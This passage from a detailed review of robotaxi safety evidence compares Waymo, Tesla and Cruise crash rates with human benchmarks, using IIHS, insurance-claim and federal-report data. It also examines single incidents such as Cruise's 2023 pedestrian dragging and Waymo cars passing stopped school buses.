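| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.32 | 1.93 | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.28 | 1.23 | 77% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0.24 | 2.32 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0.23 | 2.77 | 92% |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities (0.52 to 0.86) than the human benchmark does (1.95 to 6.71), so most of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction comes from the estimate of human crashes.

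The reductions also differ by type of crash. The counts below cover injury crashes in all five areas but omit a few rarer types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
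| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's table doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit the vehicle in front from those in which another driver hit its car from behind. IIHS made that distinction, using data from fewer miles.

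### The independent count by IIHS

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the reporting problem by removing from the driverless total the crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

They began with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation off, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-lot gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

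The researchers read the company's narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

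The researchers counted the 80 crashes they judged reportable and the 79 they judged possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of those, no human driver was in the car. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, although it had only 14 of them. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found a similar 64% reduction in all crashes for Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's.

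| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary, gives 4% for Austin. Neither number is very informative, because Waymo had only two crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The Phoenix figure may make Waymo look slightly safer relative to human drivers than it is. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage to the police was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human rate there probably includes more minor crashes.

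The overall human crash rate weights each city by how much people drive there, but Waymo's miles are distributed differently among the cities. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes and changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

The judgments about which crashes to count affect the result far more. The sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymos. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate at over 7 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the authors considered clearly reportable would put it 88% below the human rate. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the authors had wrongly excluded about 128 of the 308 crashes they left out.

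One check suggests that they did not. The SGO data record some police involvement in 68% of the crashes the authors called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rejected ones. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would bring its count to about 113, still some 40% below the number expected from human drivers.

IIHS found that in front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but with 13 such crashes the interval is wide, from 65% less often to 3% more often. This smaller reduction probably explains why Waymo's own table shows a reduction of only 48%.

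### Why San Francisco looks so different in the two studies

IIHS puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Part of the gap arises because the two figures count different crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of about 76%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in the human benchmark.

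Waymo's benchmarks for human crash rates can be compared with those of IIHS once the 32% correction is removed. The two teams worked separately but got almost the same rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In Phoenix, both found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles. In Los Angeles, Waymo found 1.69 and IIHS found 1.73. In San Francisco, however, Waymo found 4.56 and IIHS found 1.27.

The likely reason is geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco during their study. They consider the wider region a reasonable comparison and say that a narrower one would have required extra assumptions. Waymo used a smaller area and gave more weight to its busiest streets.

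The narrower benchmark is better in principle, because a fleet that works in San Francisco should be compared with people driving there. But the choice of benchmark has a large effect on the results, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Using the IIHS rate there instead, with the correction for unreported crashes restored, would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in that city from 90% to 64% and its overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, so the dispute over the benchmark is about the size of its advantage.

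### Who did the work, and who supplied the data

The most common objection to Waymo's studies is that Waymo wrote them. In the Bloomberg article that The Argument criticized, the researcher Henry Liu called the numbers promising but said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and lacked the raw data. The Argument, whose writer disclosed being married to a Google employee, replied that anyone can download the data. The journalist Timothy Lee, whose team at Understanding AI checks Waymo's crash reports and has occasionally found errors, told the magazine that independent work would be more credible but that no one else has taken it on.

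Six months later IIHS had done so, for a period ending in 2024. IIHS used a different method and a stricter benchmark for San Francisco, so its result removes much of the worry that Waymo's analysts chose a comparison that favored Waymo. The result still depends on Waymo's data, since Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers.

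Waymo might also leave some crashes unreported. Waymo responds that it must report every injury and airbag deployment it knows of, that its sensors detect contact, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. Human drivers also leave crashes unreported, and the injury results are corrected for this. The airbag results are not, but they show the same 82% reduction, which offers some reassurance about the human crash figures.

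Teoh and colleagues at IIHS also criticize the federal data. They call their own method unsustainable because it relies on three people reading every narrative, which won't be feasible as fleets grow. They found that companies filed several reports on the same crash without indicating which version was best. Nearly every narrative had redactions, some companies redacted the whole text, and "minor damage" could describe a wide range of damage.

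They ask NHTSA to identify the main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as police databases, and record whether the software or a human was driving at impact. They also want companies to report mileage by month and place. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in its summary that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers," but that the present system couldn't monitor a large expansion.

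### Sober drivers, blame and freeways

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of all drivers on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Streetsblog NYC (2026), reporting the IIHS results, called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline. IIHS cautions that beating human drivers doesn't make a fleet "safe." It considers comparisons with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive equally legitimate.

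Waymo answers that its studies measure the change from the status quo, which is how researchers usually assess a new safety technology. It adds that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so the crash rate for that kind of driving can't be calculated directly. Insurance records do allow a comparison with newer cars, and Waymo's advantage over them is only slightly smaller.

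Waymo's 82% advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if sober, attentive drivers in good cars crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver. The British figures that Perren and colleagues cite link 17% of collisions to impairment and distraction, which suggests a much smaller difference, although police surely miss some distracted drivers and American roads differ from British ones. A stricter benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage, but probably not to zero.

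Another difficulty is that these crash counts ignore blame, so they include crashes in which someone runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Waymo leaves fault out because it considers it a legal question, and the human benchmark doesn't account for fault either. IIHS did judge who contributed most, and found that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. If each human crash has one main contributor and involves 1.8 vehicles, the national average, a human-driven car is the main contributor in a little over half of its crashes. By this rough estimate, Waymos caused crashes about 90% less often than human drivers did. However, the IIHS judgments rely on narratives that Waymo wrote.

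Crash counts should include crashes in which the driverless car was not legally at fault, because the car may still have helped to cause them. For example, if a robotaxi stops for no good reason and is hit from behind, the other driver is usually legally at fault, but the robotaxi helped to cause the crash.

Neither study covers freeways. Waymo excludes them from the crash counts and the benchmark on its website, and says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. In the IIHS data, 22% of police-reported human crashes happened on interstates and freeways. A low crash rate on city streets doesn't prove that the rate would be low at 65 mph, where the hazards are different and the car takes longer to stop. The results also may not hold in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

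According to The Argument, Liu said that the right comparison was human driving on city streets, not the national average. The magazine agreed and added that this comparison helps Waymo, because San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the average American road. Waymo's own comparison already uses local streets.

### New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers

Robotaxis in New York would largely replace Ubers, Lyfts and yellow taxis, so critics there want them compared with professional drivers. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College research program led by former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz published such a comparison. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, described the city's for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than its average driver. It put Waymo's nationwide rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5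 times the for-hire rate, although Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile.

The alarming figure was based on very few serious crashes. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported that the researchers counted 3 for Waymo nationwide and 16 for New York City's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, notes that one of Waymo's three was the fatal San Francisco pile-up, in which the Waymo was empty and stopped at a red light.

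The researchers retracted the safety analysis after Waymo pointed out errors. They cited discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes and in how city agencies define them. Nessen (2026) reported in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that the revised version reversed the finding. In that version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

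The first version put Waymo's crash rate at 1.5 times the for-hire rate, and the second put it 87% below. If Waymo's own rate was the same in both versions, the for-hire rate must have risen almost twelvefold. If the claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than average relied on the same crash count, most of that advantage would disappear as well.

The revised figures still compare driving in places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles with driving in New York, where Waymo had run only a small pilot with a person behind the wheel. This time, the mismatch may favor Waymo. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, had objected to the first version partly because it extrapolated from one place to another, and the same objection applies to the revised figure of 87%.

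Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but asks for more miles of driving in more conditions. It also proposes requiring robotaxi companies to compare their safety with that of for-hire drivers before they can get a license. City Journal, which treated the original report as an attack on robotaxis, observed that it largely conceded that they are safer than typical human drivers. Schwartz told Nessen that professional drivers crash less per mile than other drivers, and that he expects robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professionals.

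Comparing driverless cars with ride-hail drivers is sound, because a passenger who takes a Waymo instead of an Uber is replacing an Uber driver, not an average driver. Waymo replies that no public data cover both the crashes and the mileage of taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. The problems with New York's data tend to support Waymo's point.

An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco with those of Uber drivers and with other estimates for human ride-hail driving. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

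## Insurance claims, crash types and fleets that publish no mileage

Crash rates don't show who was responsible for a crash, but insurance claims can help establish that. Outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. For other fleets, they can compare the types of crash that occur, although this can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

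### What insurance claims add

A third-party liability claim is a demand for payment from someone who blames another party for injury or damage. If a speeding driver hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash would go into the federal data, but Waymo would rarely have to pay for it. Claims can also cover small collisions that nobody reported to the police.

In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the cars drove 25.3 million miles without a human driver and had 9 property-damage claims and 2 bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Chance is unlikely to explain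 these reductions, because even the 95% upper limits for Waymo's totals, 15.7 and 6.3 claims, are 80% and 76% below the human figures.

The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Human drivers in these newer cars would have had about 64 property-damage claims and 20 injury claims over the same distance, so old cars account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

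The 92% reduction is larger than the 82% in Waymo's injury-crash data, as expected if other drivers cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes. It is also close to the rough 90% estimate based on the IIHS judgments of blame, and it depends less on Waymo's own account because someone other than Waymo makes the claim.

Claims have their own biases. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay out for many reasons besides responsibility. A Waymo's cameras record its collisions, so a false claim against it may be harder to sustain than one against an ordinary driver, but people may also be quicker to claim against a rich company. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. Both companies also had an interest in the outcome, since Waymo was evaluating its own product and Swiss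 Re works in the market for insuring such products. Outsiders cannot check the individual claims the way they can check federal crash reports.

The study covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, but Jang relied on it for claims figures in his 2026 paper on insurance pricing. In July 2026 the insurers' association NAMIC said the industry needed credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before it could price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

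Some insurers have set prices anyway. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when they use Full Self-Driving, and that Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's fleets in London and Munich. But a price also reflects forecasts and competition for customers, and Lemonade's discount covers a system that a human must supervise.

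### Comparing types of crash

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of crash types for Waymo in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They found that the company's cars had no crashes of some types common among human drivers, such as running off the road and hitting fixed objects. However, only 65,000 of the 6.1 million miles were driverless, and trained operators were ready to take over for the rest, about 99% of the distance.

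*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) extends the idea to every company that reports under the SGO. It compares the share of crashes of each type, which requires no mileage. However, a type of crash can be rarer per mile and still make up a larger share of the total, as front-to-rear crashes do for Waymo.

After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, Jang had 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. He compared the 828 that happened by the end of 2024 with the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes whose data end that year. He used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each incident by crash type from the company's narrative. Since the SGO includes many trivial collisions, Jang selected comparable crashes in two ways. One required an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other used the model to estimate whether a reasonable person would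 have reported the crash to the police. He accepted a difference only if it held under both.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes passed this test. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human crashes, depending on the selection rule. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in Cruise's 2022 left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

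The first result is better supported. The model's crash types matched the coded fields in the federal data only 74% of the time, but its errors on single-vehicle crashes were overcounts, so correcting for them makes the difference larger. Waymo's published injury counts also give a ratio of about 0.16.

The coded fields don't show which crashes involved a turn across another vehicle's path, so Jang set an upper limit by counting every crash between vehicles in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. Even so, the ratio was only 0.57 to 0.76, but it rose above 1 when he reweighted the national sample to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. Route choice may also matter, since a fleet that avoids difficult left turns will have fewer left-turn crashes.

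### Who hits whom from behind

Quasi-induced exposure is a way to estimate how often a group of drivers causes crashes without knowing how far they drive. It assumes that drivers who get hit are a roughly random sample of traffic, so the number of times a group gets hit can be used in place of its mileage.

Suppose a fleet hits the car in front a times per million miles, and other drivers hit it from behind b times per million miles. Mileage cancels out of the ratio a/b, so the ratio can be calculated from crash counts alone. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind. If other drivers hit the fleet as often per mile as they hit anyone else, a/b is the fleet's rate of hitting the car in front divided by the human rate.

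Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another driver hit them from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the finding is much less certain for other companies.

Abrupt braking could bias the result. If it doubled the rate at which other drivers hit automated cars, the ratio would halve even though automated cars hit others just as often as before. The corrected figure would be 0.24. To account for the whole difference, other drivers would have to hit automated cars about eight times as often per mile as they hit human-driven ones.

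Jang looked for this bias by checking how often cars were stationary when hit from behind. Automated cars were stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. The IIHS rates per mile allow a better test. Waymo's cars hit the car in front at 0.09 times the human rate and were hit from behind at 0.60 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's ratio. The two studies share many crashes, but the agreement suggests that his method works and that braking has not inflated Waymo's advantage.

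### Traps in the federal data

Companies describe driverless operation differently in their reports. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote" even when nobody was in the car. An analyst who selects only "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Including "Remote" adds 120 crashes, but a remote operator may have been driving the car in some of them.

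Tows are a poor sign of damage because a company may send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself. In Jang's full set of incidents, trucks towed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other party's vehicle in 159. When any tow made a crash count as serious, the share of crashes that happened while reversing was 10.3 times the human share, but no reversing crashes remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

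Driverless crashes look milder partly because many of the cars are empty. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. But 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among driverless crashes with a passenger, the injury share was 44%, which reduces the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury-crash rate, but they probably don't explain most of its advantage, because airbag deployments depend much less on passengers and show the same 82% reduction.

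The narratives can mislead software too. The coded contact points showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the narratives. Jang attributes this difference to how companies frame their accounts, and he used the coded fields for his rear-end ratio.

### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September, over nearly 2 million miles. That is about 12 per million miles, though given chance variation the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 17. The driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample came to about 7 per million miles before the researchers removed minor ones. Tesla's rate looks worse, especially since companies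 now have to report fewer minor crashes than they did then. But the two fleets drove in different places, and the total crash rate is a poor guide to injuries.

The driverless figures don't support Motorhead's further claim that Tesla's crashes have grown faster than its mileage. Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles on July 22, which leaves about 1.6 million for the rest of the period. There were three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The rate was therefore 16 to 24 per million miles up to the announcement and 9 to 11 afterwards. The numbers are too small to establish that the rate fell, but they don't suggest that it rose.

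In the announcement, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead's count includes six driverless crashes in May and June. The claim and the count can both be true if "notable" excludes those crashes.

The reports also need to be read individually. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care, so the data list the incident as a collision with a fixed object and an injury requiring hospitalization.

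A remote operator was driving in five other Tesla crashes, two of them before January 22. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it failed to mark a remote operator in the driver field. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

The crash count for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, can mislead on its own. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a total of eight crashes in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of these happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, while both injury crashes happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver aboard.

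Researchers can use Zoox's crash reports to compare crash types, but they can't calculate a crash rate without mileage. For Chinese operators they lack even the crash reports, because the SGO doesn't apply to driving in China.

### Why supervised miles are different

Tesla's best-known safety figures come from FSD (Supervised), which requires a human to watch the road. In February 2026 the company reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles, which Tesla compares with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

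These figures measure the software and the human together. Suppose the software makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the human catches 999 out of 1,000 of these mistakes. Together they would crash once every 10 million miles, but the software alone would crash a thousand times as often.

The rates below, from *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, show the effect of combining the two kinds of driving in San Francisco's early data.

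| Type of driving | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | 9.21 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 0.99 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.46 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 0.27 | 63.9 |

Pooling all four gives 18.5 crashes per million miles, but Cruise's driverless cars crashed at more than three times that rate.

Tesla's comparison has problems even as a measure of supervised driving. Tesla says its "U.S. average" divides the national mileage of all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes that required a tow, but it bases its own count of major collisions on the deployment of airbags and other restraints. To separate highways from other roads, it applies the proportions seen in manually driven Teslas to the national figure.

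In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old. He also calls an earlier version of the figures "marketing puffery". Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the better comparison, and this removes the differences in vehicle age and recording. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the miles driven with it may be easier or harder than those driven manually. Outsiders also struggle to check the worst crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had to work from redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

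Tesla's European evidence has the same limitation. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 793,000 miles of supervised engineering tests in eight countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording excludes collisions with other causes. Even a record with no collisions at all would be weak evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three police-reportable crashes over that distance, at the rate IIHS found in American cities.

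### What a fair comparison between companies needs

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that analysts should start with the claim they want to test and then decide what data they need. Instead, they often take whatever reports a regulator has collected and use them to rank companies.

Under the paper's requirements, a count of federal reports could not establish that Tesla's driverless cars injure people more often than Waymo's in Austin, where both companies operate. Analysts would need one definition of an injury crash that settles whether an alleged injury from a pothole counts. They would also need each company's driverless miles in Austin, with remotely driven miles listed separately, and enough detail about roads, hours and weather to compare driving under similar conditions. Both companies would have to detect and record crashes in the same way, because a fleet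 that misses minor injuries would otherwise look safer.

The companies each have an interest in the result, but the paper doesn't propose excluding them because they hold most of this information, including mileage and logs that nobody else has. It recommends that they disclose their methods and that independent researchers repeat the analysis, through controlled access to private data if necessary. It also urges developers and regulators to decide what to record before deployment, because missing details may be impossible to recover later.

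## What investigations of single incidents reveal

Investigators of a single incident use vehicle logs, video, software records and interviews to work out what the sensors detected, what the software predicted, which commands it sent and what the people involved did. These details can help explain why a particular crash happened, which can't be learned from a crash rate calculated over millions of miles.

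A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, but it can prove that a fault exists. Because the cars in a fleet share their software, the fault is probably present in all of them. Once engineers know the cause, they can search driving logs for similar situations and simulate them to estimate how often the fault would recur.

### Cruise's pedestrian dragging

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

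| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
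| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |
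| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The car moved off because its software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. The software kept the car in place after some collisions but pulled it out of traffic after many others. A mapping error contributed by preventing the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The car stopped when it did only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

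Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented it, but also that a human could not have reacted that fast. Koopman objects that the car should have been going more slowly. The car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, and California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

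Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its remedy was an update that would have kept the car stationary.

This fault would probably not have been visible in crash rates. Waymo estimates that human drivers on its routes have about 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles. The Cruise fault would add between one and ten over the same distance, so an otherwise excellent fleet could have it and still look much safer than human drivers. This event would also count as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman.

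Cruise's first written account left out the dragging as well. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next morning. They planned to play a video without explaining it, but connection problems disrupted three of the meetings and nobody described the dragging aloud. Neither the report Cruise sent NHTSA that day nor a second report ten days after the crash mentioned it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. However, Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

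This also matters for the crash statistics, because IIHS and Jang classified crashes from narratives that companies wrote. Anyone who relied on Cruise's first report would have learned only that another driver had thrown a pedestrian into the car's path.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving past them.

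Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

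The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and decided on December 2 to issue a recall. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. One car in Austin passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by GovTech.

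Koopman has warned of this kind of event, in which an update introduces a new defect. He told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. But resetting a count of crashes would not have helped here, because there were no crashes. The evidence came from citations, cameras on the buses and Waymo's monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), because of media reports.

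Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance center the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, described the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The behavior looked the same as in the autumn, but this time a person had made the mistake. A count of passed buses would not distinguish between the two causes, which need different remedies. Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin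 school bus*.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said its cars were still safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12, four of them before the Waymo did, but a rate can't be calculated from one bus stop. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often people pass buses illegally, but the company left them out of its recall report. When it announced the recall, it cited its twelvefold advantage in pedestrian injury crashes, which covers all its driving and reveals little about the small part of it that takes place near loading school buses.

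### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo was leaving an elementary school where it had just dropped off a passenger. Cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked around its front and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the curb. A remote worker called 911, which nobody at Cruise appears to have done after its 2023 crash.

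These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't identify a technical fault or a cause. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the student at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

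The comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, though, so it tests braking but not the choice of speed. Under constant braking, the drop in the square of a car's speed depends only on how hard it brakes and over what distance. Waymo's figures are 17 mph before braking and 6 mph at impact, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. A 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet earlier, and the limit where she crossed was 25 mph. The calculation is rough and relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, because the NTSB has not published one.

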